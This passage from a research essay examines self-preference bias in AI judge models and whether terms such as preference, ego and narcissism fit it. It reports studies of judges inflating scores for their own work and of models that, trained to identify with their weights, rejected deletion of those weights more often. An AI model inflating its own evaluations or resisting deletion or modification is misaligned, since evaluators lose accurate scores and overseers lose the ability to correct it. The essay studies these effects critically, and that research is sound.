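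Whatever explains the effect of choice, researchers should ask a model about its attitudes in a separate conversation from the one in which it votes. If a model has just voted for its own text, that vote is part of the conversation and may lead it to say that it values its own work. The statement would then be a consequence of the vote, not independent evidence of why the model voted that way.

### Do stated values predict choices in general?

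What models say often predicts their choices poorly, even when they aren't talking about themselves. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, tested 25 models on about 2,300 situations in which a user needs advice. They based the situations on psychological questionnaires and reworded the questionnaire items to be about giving advice as well. The models' questionnaire answers predicted their recommendations poorly. For example, many agreed that one should think before acting but often recommended the impulsive option.

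The measured size of this gap depends heavily on which answers models are allowed to give. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared two rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models. One ranking came from the model's choices between pairs of values, and the other from its choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side every time, the correlation between the rankings was about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons, because the researchers left those answers out of the ranking. When models could also answer this way in the dilemmas, many correlations fell to around zero or below because so few firm choices remained.

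Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its prompt before presenting the dilemmas. This rarely brought the model's choices closer to the ranking and often moved them further away. The stated values therefore had little control over the choices, even when they were in the prompt.

None of these experiments asked judges how they regard their own work and compared the answers with their votes. A mismatch would be weak evidence against a preference, because similar mismatches occur for values that have nothing to do with the self. If the answers and votes matched, researchers would need to check the result with several formats, including one that lets the judge say it has no preference.

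### When training shapes both

Even if a model's statements about itself reliably matched its grading, that wouldn't show that the two have the same source. Training affects both, and a model could learn to praise its own work and to call itself proud of it as two separate habits, for instance by imitating authors who do both.

A researcher could test whether a model's statement that it favours its own work depends on that tendency by changing one and seeing whether the other changes too. When Panickssery and colleagues trained models to recognise their own summaries, the models voted for those summaries more often. The training examples contained no statements about attitudes. If such a model also became more likely to say, in a new conversation, that it favours its own work, its self-report would track its behaviour to some extent. A researcher could also train a model only to deny any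 bias. If its votes stayed the same, the training would have changed only what the model says about itself.

A judge could also predict how often it will choose its own text, while a second model predicts the same thing about the judge from the same background information. If the judge is consistently more accurate, it probably has some information about itself that the second model lacks. If it is not, its description of itself may come from general knowledge about language models. For example, a judge that reports having a self-preference bias might only be repeating published research on the bias.

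## What do intentional, dispositional and mechanistic descriptions each claim?

Chae and colleagues' judges scored a set of story constraints 0.43 points higher when it was labelled as their own selection. One explanation is that the judges want their own work to win. A more cautious description is that they tend to favour whatever they take to be theirs. A researcher could also trace the label's effect through the network without mentioning wants. All three descriptions fit the scores, but they make different claims about the judges, so different evidence could refute each one.

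### Does it help to say that the judge wants to win?

People often predict a chess program's next move by assuming that it wants to protect its king. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance. It means treating a system as a rational agent, working out what it should believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly.

Dennett, in *True Believers*, describes two opposing views of what makes it true that a person has a certain belief. One view treats this as an objective fact about what is inside the person, like having a virus, while the other treats it as a matter of interpretation, like having style or talent. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, defends a position in between, which he calls mild realism. It holds that beliefs and desires are patterns in what people do, and that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than listing every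 item.

He illustrates this with ten rows of ninety dots, in which runs of ten black dots alternate with runs of ten white ones. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule takes far fewer, even with a list of misprinted dots added. As the misprints increase, the list grows until using the rule saves no bits, and then no pattern is left.

The own-label effect is a real pattern by this standard, though a faint one. If scores follow a bell curve, knowing the label saves about

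$$\frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\text{variance of all the scores}}{\text{variance once the label is known}}$$

bits per score. For "dimensionality", the quality the label affected most, the averages and standard deviations that Chae and colleagues report give variances of about 2.64 and 2.56. That saves 0.022 bits per score, or a little over 100 bits across the 4,800 scores. The calculation is rough, because repeated scores of the same set aren't independent.

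The rule that saves those bits is that labelling work as the judge's own raises its score by about half a point. On these data, "the judge wants its own work to win" saves no more bits, and it also requires assuming that the judge believes the label.

The results for research proposals don't support attributing a desire to the judge either, because labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score but lowered its feasibility score. The judge could be admitting a weakness to make its praise more convincing. But this explanation requires an extra belief, which also makes the description longer, and nothing else in the scores supports that belief.

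Labels also affect scores when the judge's own work isn't involved. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) tested judges on 90 texts whose file names suggested different authors. It reports a small bias towards people over language models, while texts without an informative label often scored lower than texts with either label. Wanting to win wouldn't make a judge favour a person. These results and the own-label effect both fit a broader rule that judges adjust their scores to what a label implies about the author.

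### A prediction that only a goal makes

Dennett's standard may be too easy to meet. We can predict a thermostat by saying it wants the room to be warm, but most people feel this is the wrong way to talk about thermostats. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter rule, the "unity condition", which allows words such as "want" only when they unify episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. A judge that raises a number in response to the word "own" doesn't meet this condition, because that response already unifies the cases.

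To meet this standard, the judge would have to act differently under different conditions to get the same result. A researcher could keep the texts and labels fixed and change what the scores are used for. In one version, the set with the lowest score wins extra development time, so high scores hurt the judge's own work. The table shows how labelling a text as the judge's own should change its score if the judge believes the label and understands the rules.

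| What the judge learns about the scores | It has a habit of praising "own" work | It scores honestly but expects its own work to be better | It wants its own work to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest score wins | Raise it | Raise it | Raise it |
| Nobody will use the scores | Raise it | Raise it | No change |
| The lowest score wins | Raise it | Raise it | Lower it |
| The highest score wins, and a reliable test has already shown how good each set is | Raise it | No change | Raise it |

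If labelling a set as the judge's own still raises its score when the lowest score wins, the prediction from "it wants its own work to win" is false. This test requires a judge that can use the rule, and a researcher could check this by telling it to help a particular set and seeing whether it lowers that set's score. A judge might also want to win but refuse to misreport quality, so it would look like an honest judge in some rows. Choices between equally good sets would test such a judge more fairly, because it could help its own set without giving a false score.

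The last row would be new for the own-label effect. Chae and colleagues say it is unclear whether the effect appears in tasks with verifiable answers.

Bias creates another difficulty for the intentional stance. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) counts any object as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it is rational. A rational judge that wanted only to score quality would ignore a label that carried no information about quality. We can still describe a biased judge as rational if we attribute to it another desire, or a false belief about how good its work is. But if we choose the desire after seeing the scores, we can make almost any behaviour look rational. The intentional description is informative only if we fix the desire in advance and use it to predict scores we haven't seen, because those predictions could be wrong.

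### A profile of tendencies

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has a different account of belief, which he later extended to other attitudes such as desire. To have an attitude is to have enough of the tendencies we associate with it, including tendencies to act, think and feel in certain ways. Suppose a woman says she wants to live by the sea and reads about houses there every evening, but has turned down two good jobs on the coast. She has some of the tendencies of someone who wants to move. On Schwitzgebel's account, there may be no further fact that settles whether she wants to.

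A preference for one's own work would also involve a set of dispositions. Language models have some of them, but we don't know whether they have many of the others.

| Tendency | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Scores text higher when told that the text is its own | Present in all ten judges that Chae and colleagues tested |
| Favours its own text when nobody names the author | Varies by judge and task; some judges do the reverse |
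| Favours itself in decisions outside grading | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash often did, but a false name in the prompt could shift their favour to the rival |
| Says that it values its own work | Unknown for judges, and models often leave out what influenced them |
| Gives something up so that its own work wins | Unknown |
| Is pleased when its own work wins | Unknown, and perhaps impossible for a language model |

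A judge with only the tendencies in the first and third rows would be an in-between case. "It prefers its own work" would be a fair summary for someone deciding whether to hide authors' names, but would mislead someone trying to predict whether the judge would sabotage a rival. However, these results come from different models, so they don't show that any one judge has even this combination of tendencies.

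If the tendencies belong together, a judge that responds strongly to an own-label should also be less likely to give up its own draft and more likely to assign itself a task. In Chae and colleagues' data, the gap between the two labels was largest for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, at 0.65 points, and smallest for Llama 4 Maverick, at 0.19. A researcher could offer all ten judges points for replacing their own draft with an equally good one and see whether Qwen requires more points than Llama to switch. With ten judges, the correlation between the label gap and the points required would have to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test needs more judges. If the correlation were near zero across many judges, the tendencies would be separate habits and "preference" would be a poor name for them.

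Hausman objects that if a preference is just a choice, it explains nothing. The same objection applies to a single tendency. A profile of tendencies is more informative, because someone who knows a few of them can predict others. But a full explanation also needs the mechanism that produces them.

Allowing "in-between" cases could also make the account impossible to disprove, since almost any mixture of results could be described that way. A researcher can avoid this by writing down the profile before the experiment and saying how much of it would count. The row about pleasure is a separate problem, because nobody knows whether a language model can feel anything. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, mentions that Schwitzgebel has proposed "belief\*", a modified concept of belief that avoids questions about consciousness. A researcher could define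 "preference\*" in the same way by dropping feelings from the profile, as long as nobody later treats the result as evidence of feelings.

Other philosophers require more than the right tendencies. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask both whether language models have internal representations and whether they have robust dispositions to act. They examine several theories of representation, including some on which a state represents whatever it carries information about and others on which it shares a structure with what it represents. The authorship vector would be a candidate for a representation, but the own-label effect by itself is a minimal disposition to act, because a judge can print a higher number without forming a plan or overcoming an obstacle.

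Beliefs and desires are easier to attribute to language agents, which combine a language model with stored goals and plans. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many theories of belief and desire imply that such agents have both, since we can read their goals in plain English and use them to predict what the agents do. It allows that some theories, which tie beliefs and desires closely to human psychology, might not imply this. The argument doesn't apply to a judge that receives two texts and a scoring guide, because the judge has no written goal about its own work unless someone puts one in its prompt.

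### What happens inside the judge

A mechanistic description traces the path from the label in the prompt to the score. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains how information moves between the activations of different tokens. At each layer, an attention head computes a "key" for every earlier token, which indexes the information there, and a "value", which carries it. The head also computes a "query" for the current token and collects the values whose keys best match it. When a judge is about to produce a score, it can therefore retrieve information from the words "your own selection" several hundred tokens earlier.

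The result is a shift in the probabilities of the possible scores. In this invented example, the same set gets an average of 4.6 under one label and 4.95 under the other:

| Label | "4" | "5" | "6" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Another language model" | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4.60 |
| "Your own selection" | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 4.95 |

A researcher can test whether one direction in the activations carries the effect without assuming anything about whether the judge wants something. They copy only the component along that direction from the own-label run into the other run. If the average rises to 4.95, that direction can carry the whole effect. If it stays at 4.6, the proposed mechanism is wrong or incomplete.

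Some internal states look more like preferences than others. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B to predict which of two tasks each model would choose. They found a direction in the activations that tracked the models' choices across a range of prompts and situations. When they pushed Gemma's activations along this direction, its choices changed.

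If the own-label effect is a preference in the same sense, the label should activate this direction, and removing the direction should eliminate the effect. These results would add to the evidence from the scores by showing that the same internal state affects both grading and task choice. But the direction might represent something broader, such as how good a thing seems, in which case a label that only led the judge to expect better work could activate it too. The researcher would also have to check that the judge could still tell good sets from bad ones after the removal, because the effect would disappear if the judge simply gave everything a 4.

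### Why a vector isn't yet a desire

Finding a direction that means "mine" would not show how the judge uses it. Chalmers distinguishes concepts from propositions, and both from attitudes. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, it might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we knew which proposition it was representing, the system could believe it, aim to make it true, or only be supposing it for the sake of argument.

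The same distinctions apply to the judge. "Mine" is a concept, and "this set is mine" is a proposition the judge might believe without caring about it. "My set wins" could be a forecast or a goal. An active authorship vector is compatible with all of these. To identify a goal, a researcher would have to show what the state does, for example that it combines with information about whether high or low scores win and raises or lowers the score accordingly. A state that always raises the score would be closer to a habit.

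Chalmers also separates occurrent attitudes, which are active at the moment, from dispositional ones, which can exist while inactive. In a neural network, the activations would encode occurrent attitudes and the weights would encode dispositional ones. An activation recorded during one judgment could therefore reveal at most an occurrent desire. A lasting preference would have to be encoded in the weights, in a form that produces similar activations whenever a choice affects the judge's own work.

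He suggests that AI research may need "generalised" attitudes, which don't require a mind. In this sense a thermostat can represent a room as being at 60 degrees and have 70 degrees as its goal. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* rejects talk of what thermostats want, but the two positions conflict less than they appear to. Generalised goals require so little that we learn almost nothing from saying a judge has one. It is more useful to ask how flexible the goal is, which we could measure by changing the purpose of the scores.

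### If the mechanism explains everything

Dennett's argument in *The intentional stance* implies that even if researchers had traced every step from the label to the score, describing the model as having a preference could still capture something the trace leaves out. He imagines Martians with perfect physics who can predict, days in advance, every ink mark on the paper tape that records share prices, while seeing only particles. They would still be missing something if they didn't also see the brokers as people with beliefs and desires.

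A broker who wants to sell may phone, send a message or shout across the room. Each act involves different particles, so Martians who predicted events from physics alone would need a new calculation for each. They would miss the pattern that lets anyone who knows she wants to sell expect the sale in all three cases. The physical and intentional descriptions group events differently, so both can be true.

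This reply supports calling the behaviour a preference only if there is a pattern that a mechanistic description would miss. There may be one if the judge raises scores for text labelled "yours" or "you chose this last week", does the same when the information is in Turkish, and keeps its own draft when offered a swap. "It prefers its own work" then groups cases that may have little in common inside the network. If the judge reacts only to one phrase, a mechanistic description misses nothing.

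A mechanism isn't evidence against a preference. Frankish (2024) points out in *What are large language models doing* that neural mechanisms of some sort produce human utterances too. He asks whether language models speak for reasons, as people do in conversation. People ask a question, for example, because they want to know something and believe that the hearer may know the answer. The parallel question about the judge is whether the label gives it a reason to raise the score or only causes it to do so.

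The disagreement is sharper when two judges behave alike but work differently inside. Chalmers compares two versions of "radical interpretation", the project of working out from scratch what someone believes and wants. Donald Davidson allowed only facts about behaviour, while David Lewis allowed all the physical facts. One judge might represent itself as the author and aim to win, while another looks up its score in an enormous table that happens to contain the same numbers. Davidson's interpreter would have to describe them identically. Someone who thinks of a desire as something inside the system, like a virus in a body, would examine how both judges work and say that only the first has the desire. So evidence about the mechanism could overturn an attribution that predicts behaviour perfectly, but only for people who think internal workings matter.

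### Whose preference would it be?

If the judge has a preference, that preference might belong to the trained weights, the single conversation in which the judging happens, or the character the model plays.

Beckmann and Butlin report that Chalmers and others reject the weights as a candidate because a set of weights is abstract, doesn't change during a conversation, and produces very different behaviour in different contexts. The hardware is also an awkward candidate, since one chip may process several conversations at once and one conversation may move between data centres. These problems lead to what they call the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing takes place.

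The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that successive steps of a conversation share too little beyond the transcript to form one lasting subject. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries much more than the transcript. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before Claude had written any of the line, and it influenced the words that led up to the rhyme. Something like an intention therefore lasted from one token to the next, although attention carries nothing between separate conversations.

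Whether the labels behind the own-label effect were true depends on what counts as the subject. Chae and colleagues' models chose their constraints in one set of runs and judged them in another. If the subject is the single conversation, the judge had never selected anything, so the label "your own selection" was always false. The judge could still have a preference about itself based on a mistaken belief, as Heimson, who believes he is Hume, might be proud of Hume's books. If the subject is the model as a whole, half of the own-labels were true.

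The candidates also lead to different expectations about when the effect should change:

| Subject of the preference | Which texts are really its own? | What should change the own-label effect? |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Everything that the model has written | Further training, but not a new role in the prompt |
| One conversation | Only what it wrote in that conversation | Telling the judge that the text comes from an earlier conversation |
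| A character that recurs across conversations | Whatever the model wrote as that character | Moving the model into a different character |

The reversals that Lehr and colleagues found fit better with attributing the favouritism to a character than to the weights, because the false identity changed who the model was supposed to be but not its weights.

### Is the judge only playing a part?

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in 2023 describing a chatbot as role-playing. The model has learned from an enormous range of human writing, and it continues a conversation as a suitable character would. One of their examples is the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones. Because the model has not chosen an object beforehand, it may name a different one if the user asks it to generate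 the final reveal again.

On this account, a model that favours its own work when judging may be continuing the text as a proud author would. "The judge wants to win" would then be true in the way that "Hamlet wants revenge" is true. It would help predict the model's output, but it would describe the character the model is playing rather than the model itself. The character would not be fixed either, since the same model could play an author who is embarrassed by her own work if given a different prompt.

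Beckmann and Butlin think this picture makes the characters too short-lived. They cite a study in which three models took on 275 roles, from analyst to ghost. In Gemma's activations, which have thousands of dimensions, four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles. In all three models, the main direction ran from roles like the usual helpful assistant to roles very unlike it. Models tend to stay near the assistant end unless a conversation pushes them away.

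They also ran a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, using a conversation that had led the model to speak as a conscious being. When asked ten times who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. The researchers then moved the stored keys and values from its earlier replies about 15% towards the assistant, leaving the transcript unchanged. The model now called itself a language model all ten times. They describe the result as preliminary, but it suggests that a character can persist in an internal state that later replies draw on, as well as in the transcript.

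Beckmann and Butlin distinguish a shallow role from a persona, a stable profile of values and traits that can return in many conversations. An assistant playing Voldemort as a shallow role still refuses harmful requests, but a model that has adopted Voldemort as its persona does not. The results of Gilg and colleagues are consistent with this distinction. In the default assistant, their preference direction responds strongly to tasks such as creative writing and weakly to writing a phishing email. When the model takes on an evil persona, the same direction responds strongly to phishing.

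If the own-label effect belongs to the assistant persona, it should persist when the model is lightly instructed to play a modest critic, but change when the model adopts a different persona. If it disappears as soon as the prompt mentions modesty, it was probably part of a shallow role. If it stayed the same in every persona, that would be evidence for something more basic, such as a learned link between "own" and praise.

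*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) questions whether a self-model is needed. It reports that one chat model described itself in three incompatible ways, depending on the framing. AI vocabulary appeared in one of the 25 diary entries the model wrote as itself, compared with 12 of the 25 it wrote as a fictional AI. The simplest explanation is that the model imitates human diaries. The paper argues that anyone who accepts this should also accept that the model is imitating assistant transcripts when it says "As an AI language model", because the phrase is equally typical of those transcripts.

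This is a good argument against taking self-descriptions at face value, but a recent experiment suggests that they still have effects. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained versions of five open-weight models to give different answers to what "I" refers to: the weights, the running process, the model family, the objective or a set of preferences. They removed anything that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgment from the 1,200 training dialogues for each version, leaving only factual statements, such as when the "I" would cease to exist.

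They then asked the models whether to approve changes that would end one of these things. The versions trained to identify with their weights rejected the deletion of those weights 45 percentage points more often than the untrained models. The corresponding increase was 52 points for the running process and only 8 for the objective. Most versions became more willing to give up the things they hadn't learned to identify with, so the training didn't simply make them resist change.

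The models may have learned from human writing that people protect what they are, and applied this once they were told what they were. This is still compatible with role-play, and the decisions were hypothetical, with no consequences for the models. But the result shows how a self-model could produce something like a preference without direct training for that preference. Labelling a text as the judge's own might work in the same way, if the judge then applies what it has learned about authors and their work.

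The trained models would also make good judges for testing whether the own-label effect depends on what the judge takes itself to be. When Hao and Ho described an identical copy of the model running elsewhere, the versions that identified with their weights answered "that is me" 70% of the time, and the versions that identified with the running process never did. If the effect does depend on this, labelling a text as the work of "an earlier run of your model" should raise scores from the first group and have little effect on scores from the second.

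## What do words such as narcissism and ego add or distort?

Researchers can test whether a judge model wants its own work to win, for example by changing what the scores are used for. Papers on these models have also used stronger words, including narcissism, ego, pride and self-love. Some of these words began as jokes in titles, but later papers repeated them as if they were findings.

### Narcissism as a probability

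The subtitle of *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, by Liu, Moosavi and Lin, is "When Ego Inflates Evaluation Scores". In the body of the paper, the three researchers call the effect self-bias. They didn't ask chatbots for verdicts. They studied 20 automatic metrics, built on models such as BART, T5 and GPT-2, which score a summary by how probable the underlying model finds it. If $h_1, h_2, \ldots$ are the tokens of the summary and $S$ is the source article, the score with equal weights is

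$$\text{score}=\sum_t \log p(h_t\mid h_{<t},S)$$

Dividing the sum of the tokens' log probabilities by the number of tokens and changing the sign gives the logarithm of the perplexity. If BART assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 to the three tokens of its own summary, and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 to those of a rival's, the sums are −2.3 and −4.6, so BART's summary scores higher.

A model tends to write tokens to which it assigns high probability, so a metric based on the same probabilities will usually favour that model's text. The bias was stronger when the metric used the source article, which the writing model had also been given, than when it used a human-written summary. It was also stronger when the metric and the writing model matched in size and in fine-tuning (extra training on a particular dataset).

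Nothing in this formula represents an author, so the scores can't be evidence of ego. One result even counts against an ego explanation, because shared training data mattered more than model family. T5 metrics fine-tuned on the XSum news summaries gave higher scores to the output of BART models with the same fine-tuning than to that of ordinary T5 models.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) lists "LLM Narcissism" among the problems with automatic evaluation. It uses the term only as a nickname for the same statistical effect of familiarity, in which the judge treats probable text as good text.

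### Pride in a translation

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, borrowed the word "narcissism" from Liu, Moosavi and Lin and kept it in quotation marks. They studied self-refinement in six models. In the translation task, a model translates a sentence, lists the errors and rewrites the translation, keeping the new version only if it gives that version a better score. A perfect translation scores 0, and each minor error costs 1 point and each major error 5, down to a minimum of −25. The bias is the average difference between the model's score and the true quality:

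$$\text{Bias}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\text{model's score}_i-\text{true quality}_i)$$

One Yoruba sentence was about mice that used to be diabetic and no longer were. GPT-4 translated it as being about rats without diabetes "that have developed diabetes". GPT-4 and a human rater both scored the translation −11. After two rewrites, the mistake remained and the human score was still −11, but GPT-4 gave the translation a perfect 0. On 50 examples rated by a graduate student, GPT-4's average bias rose from 8.1 points to 14.6 after ten rounds.

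This measures overrating, which needn't involve pride. A judge that misses errors will have a positive bias whoever made them. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) also points out that the method assumes models and people use the scale in the same way, so a lenient judge can look like one that favours itself.

Selection could explain part of the increase. Suppose a judge has no bias but makes random errors, scoring each translation 5 points too high or 5 points too low with equal probability. If it scores two equally good translations and keeps the one with the higher score, that score is too high three times out of four, and the average error is +2.5 points. Xu and colleagues saw growth of this kind when models picked the best of several of their own translations. The bias of LLaMA2-7B rose from 8.75 with one candidate, which selection can't explain, to 20.9 with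 32.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing favouritism. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated 100 translations from a separate system, so neither was lenient towards everything. When each model paraphrased those translations, the quality fell, but the model rated the paraphrases as better and its bias rose. The models may have favoured their own style or overlooked the errors they had just introduced, and neither explanation requires pride.

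### When a nickname becomes a cause

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, credit *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators: When Ego Inflates Evaluation Scores* with demonstrating "ego-driven score inflation". The earlier paper's experiments did find inflated scores, but the idea that ego drove them came from its title.

Yang and colleagues add another label, "Machiavellian Judges". They had two models score the answers that 20 other models gave to 100 requests, and treated answers within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale as equally good. Each of the 20 then judged such pairs twice, once in each order. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs. When neither answer was its own, it chose a designated answer both times in 43.4% of pairs. Its self-preference bias is the difference, 30.7 points.

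A judge counts as Machiavellian if this difference is above 8 points and the judge picks the better answer at least 80% of the time when the quality gap is large. Yang and colleagues say such a judge favours itself "strategically". But recognising a large gap doesn't show that, in a close case, the judge knows its own answer is no better or votes for that answer in order to gain something.

Favouring a certain style could produce the same difference. Suppose a judge favours answers with bulleted lists. It always uses lists itself, and so do half of the other models. It chooses its own answer every time the rival has no list and half the time when the rival has one, which averages 75%. When neither answer is its own, the designated answer is as likely to have a list as the other one, so the judge chooses it 50% of the time. The difference is 25 points, although authorship had no influence.

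The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned about names like this, which he called "wishful mnemonics", in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). A programmer who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he was supposed to show. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it understood something. If Yang and colleagues had called LongCat a G0034 judge, readers would still learn that it chose its own answers unusually often, but they would have no reason to suspect that it did so as a strategy.

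Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) make a similar point about the field as a whole in *Thinking Beyond the Anthropomorphic Paradigm Benefits LLM Research*. They accept that humanlike terms are often useful, but argue that the assumptions behind them can limit which approaches researchers consider.

### Does the definition of narcissism fit?

Roytburg and colleagues, who question in their title whether evaluators are really narcissists, object that people often interpret judges' biases through "anthropomorphic tropes". They note that a strong model could unfairly be called a narcissist for correctly preferring its own better answers. Their control removes much of the apparent favouritism, but they too use "narcissism" as another name for self-preference bias. Even a judge that still strongly favoured its own answers after this control would not be a narcissist in the psychological sense.

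The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual describes narcissistic personality disorder as a lasting pattern of grandiosity, need for admiration and lack of empathy, and its criteria include a sense of entitlement. Psychologists also study narcissism as a personality trait that varies in degree from person to person. The table compares these features with the closest experiments on models.

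| Feature | Closest experiment | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Grandiosity: an inflated sense of one's own importance | Judges overrate their own answers | A high score for one answer isn't a high opinion of oneself |
| Entitlement: expecting special treatment | None; "unearned credit" in Roytburg and colleagues' formula is a name for votes | Any sign that the judge expects others to favour it |
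| Need for admiration | GPT-4o, told it was ChatGPT, rated a job candidate who praised GPT 5.17 and one who praised Gemini 4.98 | Any sign that the model seeks praise or depends on it |
| Lack of empathy | None | Someone whose feelings the judge could ignore |

*neuralFOMO* (2025) comes closest to testing grandiosity, because it has models compare themselves directly with other models. It defines narcissism as persistently rating oneself above one's peers, and finds the strongest "narcissistic profiles" in DeepSeek-chat, Qwen and Grok-3-mini. This definition is too broad, because it would count most people as narcissists. Lehr and colleagues point out that people's tendency to see themselves in a flattering light is among the most common findings in social psychology.

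### Judges that mark themselves down

"Narcissism" also describes only one direction of bias. In Yang and colleagues' study, eight of the 20 judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own answers, choosing them in both orders in 19.3% of pairs, compared with 42.2% for designated answers by other models.

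Yang and colleagues call capable judges that strongly favour others "Blindly Biased". They therefore label a judge that favours itself a schemer and one that favours others blind, although the same test measured both. The sizes of these biases are also uncertain, because the figures for Qwen3-235B-Thinking can't all be right. Its reported bias is 12.4 points overall but more than 30 on each of the three main kinds of request, which make up 86% of the questions.

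Spiliopoulou and colleagues found a negative result with a different method. They collected human ratings of 5,364 answers by nine models and fitted an equation whose main terms are

$$\text{judge's score}=\delta+\beta\cdot\text{human score}+\gamma\cdot\text{self}$$

$\delta$ is the judge's leniency, $\beta$ is how closely it follows the human ratings, and "self" is 1 for its own answers and 0 for others. For example, with $\delta = 0$, $\beta = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 0.25$, the judge gives an answer that people rated 0.5 a score of 0.65 if it wrote the answer and 0.40 if it didn't. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a positive $\gamma$. Llama 3 8B had a negative $\gamma$, mainly because it gave its own answers low marks for faithfulness to the source, although human raters saw little difference between the models on this measure.

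A researcher looking for narcissists might test only for positive values and record Llama 3 8B as unbiased. The name of a measure can encourage the same mistake. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of judges that handle images, calls its measure the "philautia score", after the Greek word for self-love. All its judges scored above zero, but a judge that marked itself down would have scored below zero, and "negative self-love" is an odd description of excessive strictness.

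### Fixing the wrong thing

Calling the bias ego suggests that the remedy is to keep a model from judging its own work. Liu, Moosavi and Lin recommend this, and *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* suggests leaving out the votes of judges from the same family as the system under test. Both precautions are sensible, but neither would remove the T5 metrics' preference for BART summaries, because the two models belong to different families and the bias probably came from their shared training data. A researcher who suspected familiar wording would check what the judge had learned from as well as who wrote the text.

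Xu and colleagues reduced the bias in translation by giving GPT-4 feedback from a metric with access to a correct translation. The feedback identified the errors but not how to correct them. On the sentence about the mice, the human score rose from −11 to −1 after two rewrites. GPT-4 had needed help finding its mistakes, and an instruction to be more modest might have lowered the scores it gave itself without improving the translation.

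Hiding the author's name is the right remedy when that label changes the score, as it did for Chae and colleagues' judges, but it does nothing about a bias that appears when judges haven't been told who the author is.

### How readers come to infer feelings

Words for human traits can also lead readers to imagine that a system has an inner life. In *AnthroScore*, Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024) measured how humanlike a text makes a system sound. They had a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of the system's name. News headlines scored higher than the research papers they cited, so journalists may not keep a paper's careful wording.

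The Association for Psychological Science's profile *Mahzarin Banaji Is Probing the Black Box of LLMs* describes how Banaji, one of the psychologists behind the "self-love" experiments, asked ChatGPT in 2023 what its implicit biases were. It replied that it was a white male. A month later it answered that, as a machine, it had only the biases it might have inherited from its training data. She concluded that it had learned to cover up its biases, as a child learns to give socially acceptable answers, and worried that "we won't know the machine's true thoughts". Two answers are weak evidence for this, because the developer might have changed the model in the meantime, or the replies might have differed by chance.

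The profile does quote the researchers' statement that their results don't indicate humanlike sentience. But it also reports that all the models paired pleasant words with their own names, their companies or their companies' chief executives. The results for chief executives were less consistent than this suggests. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o favoured OpenAI's Sam Altman over Google's Sundar Pichai in only 38% of its word choices.

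### What psychological terms contribute

Lehr and colleagues use "self-love" for the whole range of self-enhancing effects and "self-preference" for particular results. They state that their findings don't imply sentience, agency or free will. They also describe self-love as "deeply encoded in LLM cognition", which is a strong claim given that one sentence in the prompt could redirect it to a rival. The models may have a deep tendency to favour whichever identity they are assigned, but that identity is easy to change.

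Even so, the psychological idea led to better experiments, which a researcher who thought only about token probabilities might not have tried. Lehr and colleagues noted that a model might favour its own writing because it likes the style, just as an admirer of Hemingway might write like him. To separate the two, they changed which model the judge took itself to be. Word associations also don't always predict decisions. GPT-4o, for instance, strongly associates men with male-dominated jobs but doesn't systematically favour men when selecting people for them. The researchers therefore added the cases about job candidates, software and a medical chatbot.

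Avoiding all such terms can be a mistake too. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined "anthropodenial" for refusing to see humanlike characteristics in other animals. He objected to calling a kiss between apes "mouth-to-mouth contact". He argued that closely related species that behave alike under similar conditions probably do so for similar reasons.

That argument depends on shared ancestry, which language models don't have. They learned from human writing, so we should expect some humanlike patterns in their output, but a model can reproduce a pattern without the process that causes it in people. De Waal's warning still applies to how we describe behaviour. It would be misleading to report only that a sentence in the prompt changed some token probabilities, when the model favoured whichever name it had been given, even an invented one. "Identity" is a useful word for that pattern, as long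 as readers don't take it to mean that the model cares who it is.

### Plainer wordings

The findings can usually be stated without a psychological label:

| Label | Plain wording |
|---|---|
| Narcissistic evaluator | Metrics tended to give higher scores to summaries written by the model they were built on. |
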